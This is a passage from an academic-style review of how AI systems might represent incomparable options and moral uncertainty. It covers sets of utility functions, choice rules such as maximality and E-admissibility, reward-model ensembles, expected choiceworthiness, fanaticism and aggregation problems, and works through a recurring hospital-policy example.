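The same merging occurs in the training of language models. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) describes a method that learns from a graph of preferences among responses, even if those preferences are incomplete. The method then groups the responses into classes and treats those in the same class as tied.

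*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a machine that works with a set of permitted options instead of an ordering. The framework ranks all the principles but lets several share a rank. Each principle permits some options, and the machine may choose only an option that all the highest-ranked applicable principles permit. From that set, it selects the options that best serve its ordinary goals and picks one of them at random. If "maximise welfare" and "maximise fairness" share the top rank, and the first permits only option A and the second only option B, the set is empty. Baum and colleagues regard an empty set as a true moral dilemma, and they note that a designer who wants the machine never to stop must choose principles that cannot produce one. They also mention a looser definition that permits any option allowed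 by at least one of the top principles, which in this example would permit both A and B.

### Keeping several weightings

The economist Robert Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, dropped the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. He showed that a single utility function can still give the higher number to whichever of two options she prefers, but a higher number need not mean that she has a preference. In the example, the scores at w = 0.5 correctly put A above E, but they also put A above C, which the experts do not.

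A machine can use a set of utility functions to represent both its rankings and the pairs of options it cannot rank. One option is better than another if it scores higher under every function in the set, and the two are unranked if each scores higher under some of the functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave conditions under which such a set represents incomplete preferences exactly. For the policies, the set needs only one function for each w from 0.4 to 0.6.

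Philosophers have given different reasons why someone would hold several weightings at once. In *Hard Choices: Decision Making under Unresolved Conflict* (1986), Isaac Levi held that people who must act before they have settled a conflict between their values should keep considering every permissible way of weighing those values and not pretend to have chosen one. In *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz model the values themselves, and count two options as incomparable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare the permissible orderings to members of a jury, and allow that one person may hold them all.

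Their model also allows degrees, so one option can come close to being better than another. A scores higher than C when w is above about 0.417, which covers roughly 92% of the permitted range. A program could report that figure, which would be more useful than "unranked". But the figure weights every part of the range equally, and the experts' agreement doesn't justify that.

A set of weightings also contains information that the list of pairs lacks. Suppose C improves to 5.05 on both scores. All ten pairwise verdicts stay the same, and C is still unranked with A, B and E. But C now has the highest score when w is very close to 0.5, whereas the original C never had the highest score at any w. A program that stores only the list of pairs cannot detect this change.

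### Which options should remain?

When no option beats all the others, a program needs a rule for which options to keep. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Amartya Sen, 1997) distinguishes a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which is one that no other option is better than. The two coincide when the ranking is complete. If some options cannot be ranked against each other, there may be no best option, but a finite set always has a maximal one as long as the preferences contain no cycle. Sen's example is Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot rank two haystacks. Either haystack would have been a maximal choice, but starving was not.

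Four rules give four different results for the five policies.

| Rule | Keeps a policy if | Policies kept | What a user would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | no rival's lowest score is above its highest | A, B, C, E | Four overlapping ranges, with D ruled out |
| Maximality | no single rival scores higher at every weight | A, B, C | A shortlist of policies that nothing clearly beats |
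| E-admissibility | it has the highest score at some weight | A, B | "A if welfare counts for more than half, B if it counts for less" |
| Worst case | its lowest score is the highest | C | One recommendation, with no sign of a conflict |

Maximality and E-admissibility disagree about C. Maximality permits C because neither A nor B beats it at every weight. At w = 0.4, A scores 4.4 and C scores 4.5, and at w = 0.6, B also scores lower than C. But at every weight at least one of A and B scores 5 or more, so C is never the best choice. Levi's E-admissibility rules C out because it requires an option to be best under at least one permissible weighting.

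If the hospital can toss a coin between A and B, C is hard to defend under either rule. The toss gives an expected 5 on welfare and 5 on fairness, so it scores 5 at every weight and beats C by half a point. This assumes fairness can be averaged. Patients who lose under A may not consider the result fair just because the toss could have favored B, and a hospital that rejects the averaging has a reason to keep C as an option.

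A program that chooses by the worst case picks C, because C scores 4.5 whatever w is, while A and B can each fall to 4.4. C's worst case is better by only a tenth of a point, and choosing it could lose more than a point. Levi also used the worst case, but only to choose among options that had already passed his test. Applying his test first leaves A and B, and the program still cannot decide between them because both can fall to 4.4. A designer who combines rules therefore has to specify which comes first.

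The result also depends on where the range begins and ends. If the experts narrowed it to between 0.42 and 0.58, A and B would never score below 4.52, so both would beat C at every weight in the range, and C would fail all four rules. Using a range means the experts don't have to agree on one exact weight, but they may still have to agree on the range's limits to the second decimal place.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a program using maximality or E-admissibility can shortlist some of the options, add the rest to that shortlist, and shortlist again, and it will end with the same set as if it had considered every option at once. This is useful when the options arrive in batches.

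### Ranges of value and sets of probabilities

Interval-valued utility stores only a range of scores for each option, here 4.4 to 5.6 for A and 3.9 to 5.1 for E. Because the ranges overlap, interval dominance keeps E. But A scores half a point higher than E at every weight, and no expert on the panel would choose E. Intervals are adequate when the two scores can vary independently, but here both depend on the same weight w, which the ranges don't record.

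*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) builds interval scores for language models that grade other models' answers. It uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin. The evaluator first scores answers whose true scores are known, and the program records how far off each score was. With 99 such answers and an allowed error rate of 10%, the margin around each new score is the 90th smallest error. If the new answers resemble the old ones, the interval will contain the true score at least 90% of the time on average. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to several models grading together. The guarantee assumes that a true score exists, and a wide interval means that the grader is imprecise, so two answers with overlapping intervals may well have a correct ranking.

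Credal sets represent missing knowledge about the world. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Levi and the statistician Peter Walley with developing the idea and notes that credal methods often compare actions by their lowest expected value across the set. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) automates the calculation. In its example, a robot moves to the next position with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program computes the probabilities of the robot's three possible final positions at the extremes of the unknown quantities, which gives a triangle of probability assignments. It can then search that triangle for the best and worst expected scores.

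A set of probabilities and a set of weights obey the same arithmetic. The score w × welfare + (1 − w) × fairness is also the expected value of a gamble that pays a policy's welfare score with probability w and its fairness score otherwise. This is why rules devised for credal sets, such as E-admissibility, also work for weights. The meaning differs, though. Someone could in principle find out how often the robot moves successfully, whereas the hospital's experts have nothing left to discover about w. (A designer who doubts which moral theory is correct is in another position again, and could attach credences to the theories.)

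### Should the hospital take the sugar?

In *Take the Sugar*, the philosopher Caspar Hare (2010) set out a puzzle about choosing between gambles when preferences are incomplete. In the hospital's version, the managers must choose between two sealed plans. A fair coin determines which policy each plan contains, and Plan 2 comes with extra funding that adds 0.2 to both scores of whichever policy it contains.

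| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | A (8, 2) | B (2, 8) |
| Plan 2 | improved B (2.2, 8.2) | improved A (8.2, 2.2) |

Plan 2 looks better on average. Its expected scores are 5.2 and 5.2, against 5 and 5 for Plan 1, so it is 0.2 ahead however the two scores are weighted. The matching rule, which Hare calls prospectism, permits an option only if at least one way of filling the gaps in your preferences gives it the highest expected utility. No way of filling them does this for Plan 1, so the rule does not permit it. Prospectism is E-admissibility applied to gambles.

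But the managers could also consider each result of the toss separately. After heads, they would be comparing A with the improved B, and 0.2 is too small to rank one above the other. After tails, they would be comparing B with the improved A, which are also unranked. So they know before the toss that they will not prefer Plan 2's outcome once the coin lands. A rule that defers to those fully informed comparisons lets them choose either plan. Hare considered this reasoning and still thought one should take the sweetened option.

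Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014), in *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences*, replied that refusing the sugar is permissible. They defend a principle called Competitiveness. Roughly, it permits an option if you are certain that no alternative would give you something better. Plan 1 meets that condition, but prospectism forbids it, and they take this as a reason to reject prospectism.

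The two sides disagree about whether the same weight has to apply to both results of the toss. Prospectism fixes w and then averages. The case for Plan 1 relies on a high w after heads, when the plan would contain A, and a low w after tails, when it would contain B. If a correct weight exists but nobody knows it, it is the same however the coin lands, and Plan 2 is the right choice. The case for Plan 1 is stronger if no weight is correct, because then there is no correct weight to hold fixed. But a hospital that faced many such tosses and always took Plan 1 would almost certainly end up with less welfare and less fairness than if it had always taken Plan 2, which seems a good practical reason for a machine to choose Plan 2. At the least, the machine's designer must decide whether the program compares options before or after averaging over the possible outcomes.

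### Why optimisers miss hard choices

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incomparable options, because their designers build them to optimise. He considers several outputs that might seem to reveal a hard choice and finds that none does.

A single reward score most clearly cannot represent actions that cannot be ranked, because it either ranks or ties every pair. It can also miss rankings that do exist. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that a reward learned as a weighted sum of fixed features can fail to score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the first.

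Lowering a score to allow for doubt does not let a program represent two actions as unranked. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several cautious methods from the formula −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward, E is an average over its possible values and β sets the degree of caution. When the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the result is the average reward minus its variance divided by 2β. Suppose a designer gives A's scores of 4.4 and 5.6 equal probability. With β = 1, the formula gives both A and B about 4.83, while C stays at 4.5. As β approaches zero, A and B fall towards 4.4 and the program switches to C. No value of β produces a result that shows A and B are unranked.

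A Pareto front is the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every objective. For the five policies, it contains A, B and C. Wang objects that the front can include easy choices as well as hard ones. His example is the choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, because each is better on at least one objective. Similarly, a sixth hospital policy with 0 for welfare and 8.1 for fairness would join the front because it is slightly fairer than B, even though B scores higher at every permitted weight.

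The front also does not distinguish options that cannot be ranked from options that are tied. Wang imagines a shopper choosing between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. Both baskets are on the front whether she is exactly indifferent between them or cannot rank them.

High output entropy, meaning that a model spreads its probability widely over the possible answers, is just as ambiguous. A 50/50 split between A and B may reflect missing information, a judgment that the two are equal, or a real conflict. In Wang's view, training a language model on several objectives or on a written list of principles does not help either, because the training process has already settled the trade-offs between them by building a reward.

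These arguments hold for systems that keep only a score, a Pareto front or a probability. Wang's wider claim that agents designed as optimisers can never find options incomparable needs qualifying, because his own proposed solution is made of optimisers. A system's ability to find options incomparable depends on whether it keeps several rankings and compares them.

### Requiring every reward model to agree

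Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of ordinary reward models that evaluate the same case, each with its own weights for the objectives. Each set of weights would represent one permissible trade-off. The agent would prefer an option only if all the models ranked it higher, whereas engineers usually combine the models' outputs by averaging or voting. If all the models rated two options equal, the agent would be indifferent, and if they disagreed, it would report a hard choice.

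An agent might have three members, with w set to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. All three rank A above E. The member at 0.4 ranks B above A, the member at 0.5 ranks them equally and the member at 0.6 ranks A above B, so the agent reports a hard choice. If both of A's scores rise by 0.2, the member at 0.5 ranks A above B, but the member at 0.4 still ranks B higher. The agent still reports a hard choice, so it passes the small-improvement test, which MARS failed.

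Wang has not built this system and presents it as a conceptual exploration. In the example, two members, with w at 0.4 and 0.6, are enough to compare any pair of policies, because if they agree on a pair, so does every weight between them. But those two members would miss the improved version of C, which scores highest only when w is between about 0.492 and 0.508. Ties are rare under this rule because two different policies count as equal only if they score the same at every weight. That requires identical welfare and fairness scores, so a hospital that judged A and B exactly equal could not record that judgment.

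The more serious difficulty is telling permissible disagreement from error. Wang intends the members to differ only because several weightings are acceptable. He contrasts this with robust optimisation, an engineering method that also considers many weights but assumes that one of them is correct. But trained models also differ for other reasons. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) built ten reward models on top of one small language model and found that they varied even when trained on the same data. A system using a unanimity rule would report that variation as a hard choice.

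### Reward models that keep more than one number

Engineers have already used a unanimity rule for questions of fact. *CUARewardBench* (2025) evaluates models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It proposes an ensemble of models with different prompts that gives a verdict only when all of them agree and otherwise abstains. The reasoning is that reliable rewards matter more than a large number of examples when training such agents. Because each task was either completed or not, these abstentions reflect uncertainty about the facts rather than incomparability.

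Other ensembles represent disagreement between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained groups of eight reward models so that the share of models preferring a response would match the share of people who did. If 60% of people prefer one answer, a single deterministic model is off by 40 percentage points even if it picks the majority's answer. A group in which five of the eight models prefer that answer is off by 2.5 points. On real preference data, the groups matched the votes more closely than an ideal single model that always picked the majority's choice. A unanimity rule would discard useful information here too, because it would treat a seven-to-one split the same as a four-to-four split.

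*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability distribution over a bounded range of quality. It can then compute how likely one response is to be better than another, but a result of 50% has the same ambiguity that Wang found in entropy. *SPA* (2025) forms training pairs in which one response is preferred on both of two measures, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. In the hospital example, the pairs would be A over E and C over D. The other pairs do not stay unranked, though, because the system's goal gives one measure strict priority over the other.

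Two groups have tried to learn the conflicting values. Benavoli and colleagues let a person select more than one option from a set. In a simulation, they generated 100 choices from two invented utility functions, and a program recovered the functions from the choices alone, up to a rescaling that keeps the order within each function. They also explain that when a survey forces people to pick one option, someone who cannot rank two answers may choose differently the next day, and a machine that assumes complete preferences will treat the change as irrational.

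Benavoli and colleagues distinguish this case from one that looks similar, in which a person has a single utility function but cannot tell two options apart because their values are very close. She too would fail to prefer an option that had been slightly improved, so passing the small-improvement test does not prove that a person or a machine has several conflicting values.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, go further and add an explicit label. An expert compares two courses of action and answers that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The model represents each course of action by one value per objective, takes the differences between the two, and computes a score for each answer:

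- for "the first is better", half the sum of the differences, and for "the second is better", the same number with its sign reversed;
- for "equivalent", a constant α;
- for "incomparable", γ × √d × the standard deviation of the differences, plus a constant β, where d is the number of objectives and γ sets the sensitivity to conflict.

The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. For A and B the differences are 6 and −6, so their sum is zero and their spread is large. With γ = 0.141, α = 0.1 and β = 0, the probability of "incomparable" is about 52%. For A and D the differences are 5 and −1, and the probability of "A is better" is about 71%. With two objectives and β = 0, "incomparable" is more likely than either "better" answer exactly when some weights between 0.5 − γ/√2 and 0.5 + γ/√2 rank one action higher and others rank the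 other higher. Here those limits are 0.4 and 0.6, which reproduces the experts' range.

The extra label makes learning harder. Ordinary preference learning can use a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, for which any minimum that training finds is the lowest overall. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that handles all four answers sensibly has a convex loss, so training may settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that is proportional to how often the expert answers "incomparable" and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the true minimum.

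A program can work out two objectives from the expert's answers, except for which is which and an unknown factor for how strongly they conflict, but with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers equally well. If the hospital added patients' autonomy to welfare and fairness, a program could predict every answer its experts gave and still be wrong about which of the three values were in conflict. A machine meant to show people what is contested would need to get the objectives from another source. The work is mainly theoretical, illustrated with a small simulated grid.

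All of this depends on experts using the label "incomparable" correctly. Wang doubts that large surveys could rely on the label, because most people do not distinguish incomparability from indifference or from not knowing, and a small group of trained experts would not be representative. A survey could use the small-improvement test instead, which would help to distinguish incomparability from indifference but not from missing information.

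## What happens when several moral theories are combined?

A designer who is unsure which moral theory is correct may find that each theory ranks every action but the rankings conflict, whereas Wang's panel of experts agreed on everything and still had no ranking. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how someone with this uncertainty should act. They give each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. An action's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strong the reasons for the action are if that theory is correct.

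In the simplest case that MacAskill and colleagues give, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most likely that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case neither meal is better. But she finds it plausible that animal welfare does matter, in which case the risotto is better. Because the risotto is worse on neither view, they conclude that ordering the foie gras would be inappropriate, whether or not animal welfare matters. Most conflicts are harder because each action is better according to at least one theory.

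### Five ways to combine two theories

Suppose a program must choose between actions X and Y. Under theory 1, X has a choiceworthiness of 10 and Y has 0. Under theory 2, X has 0 and Y has 20. The designer has a credence of 0.6 in theory 1 and 0.4 in theory 2.

The simplest rule is to follow the most credible theory, which means choosing X. MacAskill and colleagues reject this rule, and a medical case they adapt from the philosopher Frank Jackson suggests why. A doctor's patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. One drug cures the first condition and kills anyone with the second, another does the reverse, and a third almost completely cures both. A sensible doctor would prescribe the third drug, even though one of the others is certain to be better. Similarly, a program that follows only the most credible theory can miss an action that every theory rates as nearly the best.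 The rule's result also depends on whether the designer counts two versions of a theory as one theory or two. If theory 1 is split into two versions with a credence of 0.3 each, theory 2 becomes the most credible and the choice switches to Y, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a program multiplies each theory's score for an option by its credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose it has credence 0.6 in theory 1, which scores X at 10 and Y at 0, and credence 0.4 in theory 2, which scores X at 0 and Y at 20. X gets 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Y gets 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the program chooses Y. MacAskill and colleagues defend this method as the default for theories that measure choiceworthiness in comparable units, so that a difference of 20 on theory 2 is twice a difference of 10 on theory 1.

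Some theories only rank actions. Borda scoring gives an action one point for every action below it in a theory's ranking and subtracts one point for every action above it. With two actions, the higher-ranked one gets 1 and the lower-ranked one gets −1. If credence is 0.6 in a theory that ranks X first and 0.4 in a theory that ranks Y first, X's weighted score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and Y's is −0.2.

Variance voting is for theories that give quantities but share no unit. The program subtracts each theory's average score from its scores and divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, so that every theory has the same spread. Theory 1's scores of 10 and 0 become 1 and −1, and theory 2's scores of 0 and 20 become −1 and 1. X again beats Y by 0.2 to −0.2. If the program normalises over only the two actions it is comparing, variance voting with two theories always favours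 the one with more credence.

The methods give different results when a compromise action is added. Suppose action Z scores 8 on theory 1 and 16 on theory 2, which is 80% of the highest score under each theory.

| Method | Choice between X and Y | Ranking with Z added |
|---|---|---|
| Most credible theory | X | X, Z, Y |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Y | Z (11.2), Y (8), X (6) |
| Borda scoring | X | X (0.4), Z (0), Y (−0.4) |
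| Variance voting | X | Z (0.46), X (0), Y (−0.46) |

Borda scoring misses the compromise because it records only that Z comes second on both theories, and not that it comes a close second.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sketched a fifth method in 2009, a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence and the delegates bargain. The result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If a delegate drawn at random would then decide, theory 1's delegates could expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 in their own units, and theory 2's could expect 0.4 × 20 = 8 in theirs. Z would give them 8 and 16 respectively, so both sides gain by agreeing to it, and nobody has to compare the two units. If a majority vote would decide instead, theory 1's delegates would get 10 from X and would have no reason to accept Z.

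A moral parliament can end without an agreement. The other four methods normally rank every action and treat actions with the same total as tied. A program that uses one of them therefore doesn't abstain just because its designer is uncertain. Even Eckersley's probabilities over complete rankings preserve more of that uncertainty than these totals do.

### Imprecise credences and missing units

A designer who cannot justify a credence of exactly 0.6 in theory 1 may be able to say only that it lies between 0.55 and 0.75. If p is this credence, X has an expected choiceworthiness of 10p and Y has 20(1 − p), which are equal when p is 2/3. Y leads by 9 to 5.5 when p is 0.55, and X leads by 7.5 to 5 when p is 0.75, so comparing expected values gives an indeterminate result. Borda scoring and variance voting choose X across this range because p is always above one half.

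MacAskill and colleagues say that their account would work just as well with imprecise credences. The method can still be applied, but this case shows that it may not give the same verdict as it does with precise credences. A program can also leave two actions unranked and still recommend a third. With Z available, expected choiceworthiness ranks Z first for every p from 0.55 to 0.75, so the program can recommend Z without deciding between X and Y.

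Gaps in the ranking also arise when two theories have no common unit. Suppose one unit of theory 2 is worth k units of theory 1. At the original credences, Y's expected choiceworthiness is 8k, so Y beats X only if k is above 0.75. If the designer can defend any k from 0.5 to 2, X and Y are unranked. If nothing constrains k, the program cannot rank any two actions that the theories disagree about.

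Variance voting closes this gap by dividing each theory's scores by their spread, which determines k. Theory 2's scores are twice as spread out as theory 1's, so this amounts to setting k at 0.5, and the totals are 6 for X and 4 for Y. The justification is that each theory should influence the result in proportion to its credence, whatever units it uses. This principle of fairness between theories does not show that a unit of theory 2 is worth half a unit of theory 1, so a designer who rejects the principle still has a gap.

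### How one incomplete theory can spread its silence

In the third case, one of the theories itself leaves some actions unranked. MacAskill and colleagues allow for theories that give only a partial order, as a theory with incomparable values would.

Suppose the designer gives a credence of 0.01 to theory 3, on which X and Y are incomparable, and scales the other two credences down to 0.594 and 0.396. Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires a number from every theory, and theory 3 provides none, so the sum is undefined. The program then can't rank X and Y, even though its designer is 99% sure that theory 3 is false. If almost every pair of actions is incomparable on some theory that has a little credence, the program can rank almost no pairs. MacAskill and colleagues call this the problem of infectious incomparability.

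When one theory cannot rank two options, the combined theories can sometimes still rank them, depending on how large a difference that theory permits between the options. A program can represent theory 3 by a set of utility functions, as in the previous section. Suppose Y's lead over X on those functions ranges from −50 to 50. Theory 3 can change Y's lead in the combined total by at most 0.5. Theories 1 and 2 put Y ahead by 7.92 to 5.94, a lead of 1.98, so Y still wins. Theory 3 could reverse the result only if some of its functions put X ahead by more than 198. If a theory sets no bound on the difference, or shares no unit with the others, its failure to rank the options always carries over to the combined result.

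MacAskill and colleagues propose matching the method to the information each theory supplies. They maximise expected choiceworthiness where theories provide comparable quantities, and treat the remaining theories more like voters. They discuss incomplete theories only briefly, but argue that this approach also stops gaps in one theory from creating gaps in the combined verdict.

Borda scoring could combine the theories even when one of them leaves actions unranked, because it only requires counting how many actions a theory ranks below a given action and subtracting the number it ranks above. If theory 3 leaves X and Y unranked, both score 0 and the other theories decide between them. However, this treats the missing ranking as a tie. Suppose there is also a slightly improved version of X, called X⁺, which theory 3 ranks above X but leaves unranked with Y. X⁺ now scores 1, Y scores 0 and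 X scores −1. These scores put all three actions in order, although theory 3 doesn't rank Y against either of the others.

Ignoring a theory's gap is easy to defend when the designer's credence in that theory is 0.01. If the credence were 0.9, the combined verdict would rest on theories in which the designer has a total credence of only 0.1, and the hospital would need to know that. MacAskill and colleagues do not require a verdict in every case, because their framework allows two options to be incomparable in appropriateness, their term for how suitable an option is given the chooser's moral uncertainty.

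### Fanaticism

A theory with very little credence can also determine the combined result if it assigns very large values. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot in a burning building. Through an open door on its right, the robot detects one collapsed person, who will die without help. There is a 50% chance that four residents are at home behind a closed door on its left. The robot has time to enter only one room.

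The robot has a credence of 0.99 in a utilitarian theory, under which the left room scores −1 and the right room −2 because going left saves two people on average. It has a credence of 0.01 in a theory of absolute obligations, under which the left room scores −10,000 and the right room −1,000 because the person on the right is in plain view. The expected choiceworthiness is −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right. The robot goes right because of the theory in which it has 1% credence.

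Szabo and colleagues call a method k-fanatical if, whatever theories and actions it starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that settle the whole ranking against the others. They prove the following:

- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical for every k above zero, however small.
- Choosing the action whose lowest score on any theory is highest is also fanatical for every such k, since this rule ignores credences altogether.
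- A trimmed mean, which removes a set share of the credence from each end of an action's scores before averaging, resists theories with no more credence than that share.
- Choosing the action with the highest median score, weighted by credence, is never fanatical.

The median has a serious drawback, which Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. Once one theory has more than half the credence, the others have no effect. In the example with X and Y, the median rule chooses X because theory 1 has a credence of 0.6, and it would still choose X if theory 2 gave Y a score of a million. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming may be a better compromise. But trimming 10% from each end would not change the comparison between X and Y, because both theories have too much credence to be removed.

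Variance voting would also send the robot left, because it would give both theories the same spread. Szabo and colleagues object that normalising discards differences that may be real, and they assume that the theories already share a scale. If the stakes are ten thousand times greater on one theory, it isn't obvious that a small credence in that theory should count for little. The rules they consider all return a complete ranking by definition, so the robot cannot report that the verdict depends on a theory its designers almost entirely reject.

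Szabo and colleagues think it is reasonable to let a theory with little credence break ties. Suppose two theories have equal credence and give two rooms exactly opposite scores, and a third theory with a credence of 0.01 favours one of the rooms. The third theory then decides. Szabo and colleagues assume that the theories share a common scale, so the first two balance exactly. Without a common scale, the two rooms would be impossible to rank rather than tied, and letting the third theory decide would repeat the mistake in Badea's insulin case, where property decided which diabetic lived.

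### From a voting rule to working programs

Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers should make machines uncertain about morality, and he adapted MacAskill's work into a procedure for doing so. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, restate it in four steps:

1. Merge all the theories that share a scale into one, weighting their scores by credence.
2. Give every action a Borda score for each theory that only ranks.
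3. Divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation.
4. Multiply by the credences, add the results and choose the action with the highest total.

Bogosian wanted the standard deviation in step 3 to come from a broad, representative set of actions, so that a choice that is trivial under a given theory would carry little weight. Takeshita and colleagues thought such a set too hard to choose and used only the actions under comparison. When there are only two actions, their approach makes a small disagreement count as much as a large one.

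Takeshita and colleagues then built the system by training three copies of a small language model, one each on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology (duty-based ethics) and virtue ethics, and giving the three equal credence. On a separate set of short everyday moral judgments, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the single models. Three doctoral students in philosophy also judged pairs of cases. They accepted 14 of the system's 16 answers and 13 of 16 from Delphi, an earlier model trained on common moral opinion.

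The gain over the single models is real, but it does not show that the system handles moral uncertainty well, because averaging several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy on any subject. The utilitarian examples also considered only the well-being of the person described in each sentence, whereas utilitarianism counts everyone affected. Takeshita and colleagues did not test moral dilemmas, where the theories would conflict most. All three students thought neither system would help an ethics expert, because neither gave reasons.

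In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) tested dilemmas using agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. The agents moved around small grids containing versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it or stops it by harming someone else. One theory counted all harm, and the other counted only harm the agent caused. The paper assumed that both theories ranked every action.

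Their first method, Nash voting, resembles a parliament without debate. A separate learner represents each theory and has a limited budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The program weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. With a single trolley, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track, because each learner used its whole budget. When a second trolley with unknown stakes followed the first, the learners saved votes for it, and the number of people began to affect the decision.

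Nash voting also missed compromises. In one grid, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. The harm-counting theory scored pushing −1 and diverting −2. The other theory scored pushing −4, diverting −1 and doing nothing 0. Diverting was a reasonable middle course, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from small artefacts. A parliament that falls back on a majority vote gives the same result. Some compromises appeared when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face.

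Variance voting chose to divert the trolley when the agent's credences in the two theories were similar. Ecoffet and Lehman divided each theory's scores by their average spread over all the situations the agent might meet, so larger groups also counted for more. But adding an option that neither theory favored could change the agent's choice. When they added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 under the harm-counting theory and −10 under the other, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

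Some arithmetic with their scores shows why. Suppose ten people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and the program normalises over this single choice. It diverts the trolley if its credence in the harm-counting theory is above 0.5, but adding the doomsday action raises that threshold to about 0.77. The theory's scores then range from −1 to −300, so normalising them leaves almost no difference between one victim and ten. The program could delete an action that every theory rates as worst, but Ecoffet and Lehman do not see how to extend that remedy to less obvious cases.

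### When credence becomes a share of the population

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) replaces credence in a theory with the share of people who hold a set of moral preferences. It uses 1,584 choices by 99 Dutch car commuters, who each accepted or rejected 16 transport schemes. A scheme could raise or lower the annual car tax by €300, the daily commute by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year.

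A latent class model sorts people into groups by the pattern of their choices, without the researchers defining the groups beforehand. Martinho and colleagues settled on three groups. About 14% of people cared mainly about tax, 65% wanted improvements on everything, especially injuries, and 22% cared most about travel time. An imagined AI system scored each scheme for each group, multiplied each score by the group's share of people, and added the results.

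The system ranked the 16 schemes in the same order as a simpler model that gave the whole population one set of preferences. The two models gave different results for 85 of 5,000 random pairs of schemes (1.7%). Martinho and colleagues take this as a sign that moral uncertainty can matter, but the effect is small, and despite the paper's title, the system always returned a ranking.

The combined scores don't show that the groups disagreed. One scheme cut tax and travel time but increased injuries and deaths, and another did the reverse. The tax group scored the first scheme 1.39 and the second −2.43. The travel-time group also preferred the first, by 2.88 to −0.40, but the largest group preferred the second, by 3.56 to −0.52. The combined scores were 0.48 and 1.88, so the system ranked the safer scheme first even though more than a third of the population preferred the other. A program that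 required all three groups to agree would have left the schemes unranked.

The problem of common units also arises here. The model measures each group's preferences relative to the randomness in its members' choices. If two groups of equal size care equally about deaths but one answers more consistently, the more consistent group gets larger scores and has more influence on the total.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish kinds of aggregation that designs like this one mix together. Value aggregation combines the morally relevant features of an action, such as harm and fairness. Uncertainty aggregation combines evaluations across possible facts or moral theories, as expected choiceworthiness does. Choice aggregation, which they also call social aggregation, combines different people's preferences. By this classification, Martinho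 and colleagues started from uncertainty aggregation and ended with social aggregation.

According to Baum and Slavkovik, machine ethics typically relies on moral aggregation, in which the designer combines values directly and averages over uncertain facts. Work on AI alignment, which aims to make systems act on human values, tends to use social aggregation, which combines people's views. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Social aggregation appeals to designers because they don't have to decide which moral theory is correct. But someone still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure combines them, and Baum and Slavkovik argue that these are moral choices too. The Dutch survey, for example, asked only car commuters how to weigh travel time against traffic deaths, which also affect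 cyclists and pedestrians.

In their own framework, both the evaluation of actions and the preferences people supply can be partial rankings, which may leave some options unranked against each other. They describe a program deciding whether to remove a social media post containing the photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child during the Vietnam War. Removing the post protects children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect children. If the program permits any action with at least two considerations in its favour, it leaves the post up. If a single consideration against an action rules it out, the program can permit neither action. It must then pick the less objectionable one, put off the decision or ask a person.

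## Do people and language models say when they cannot decide?

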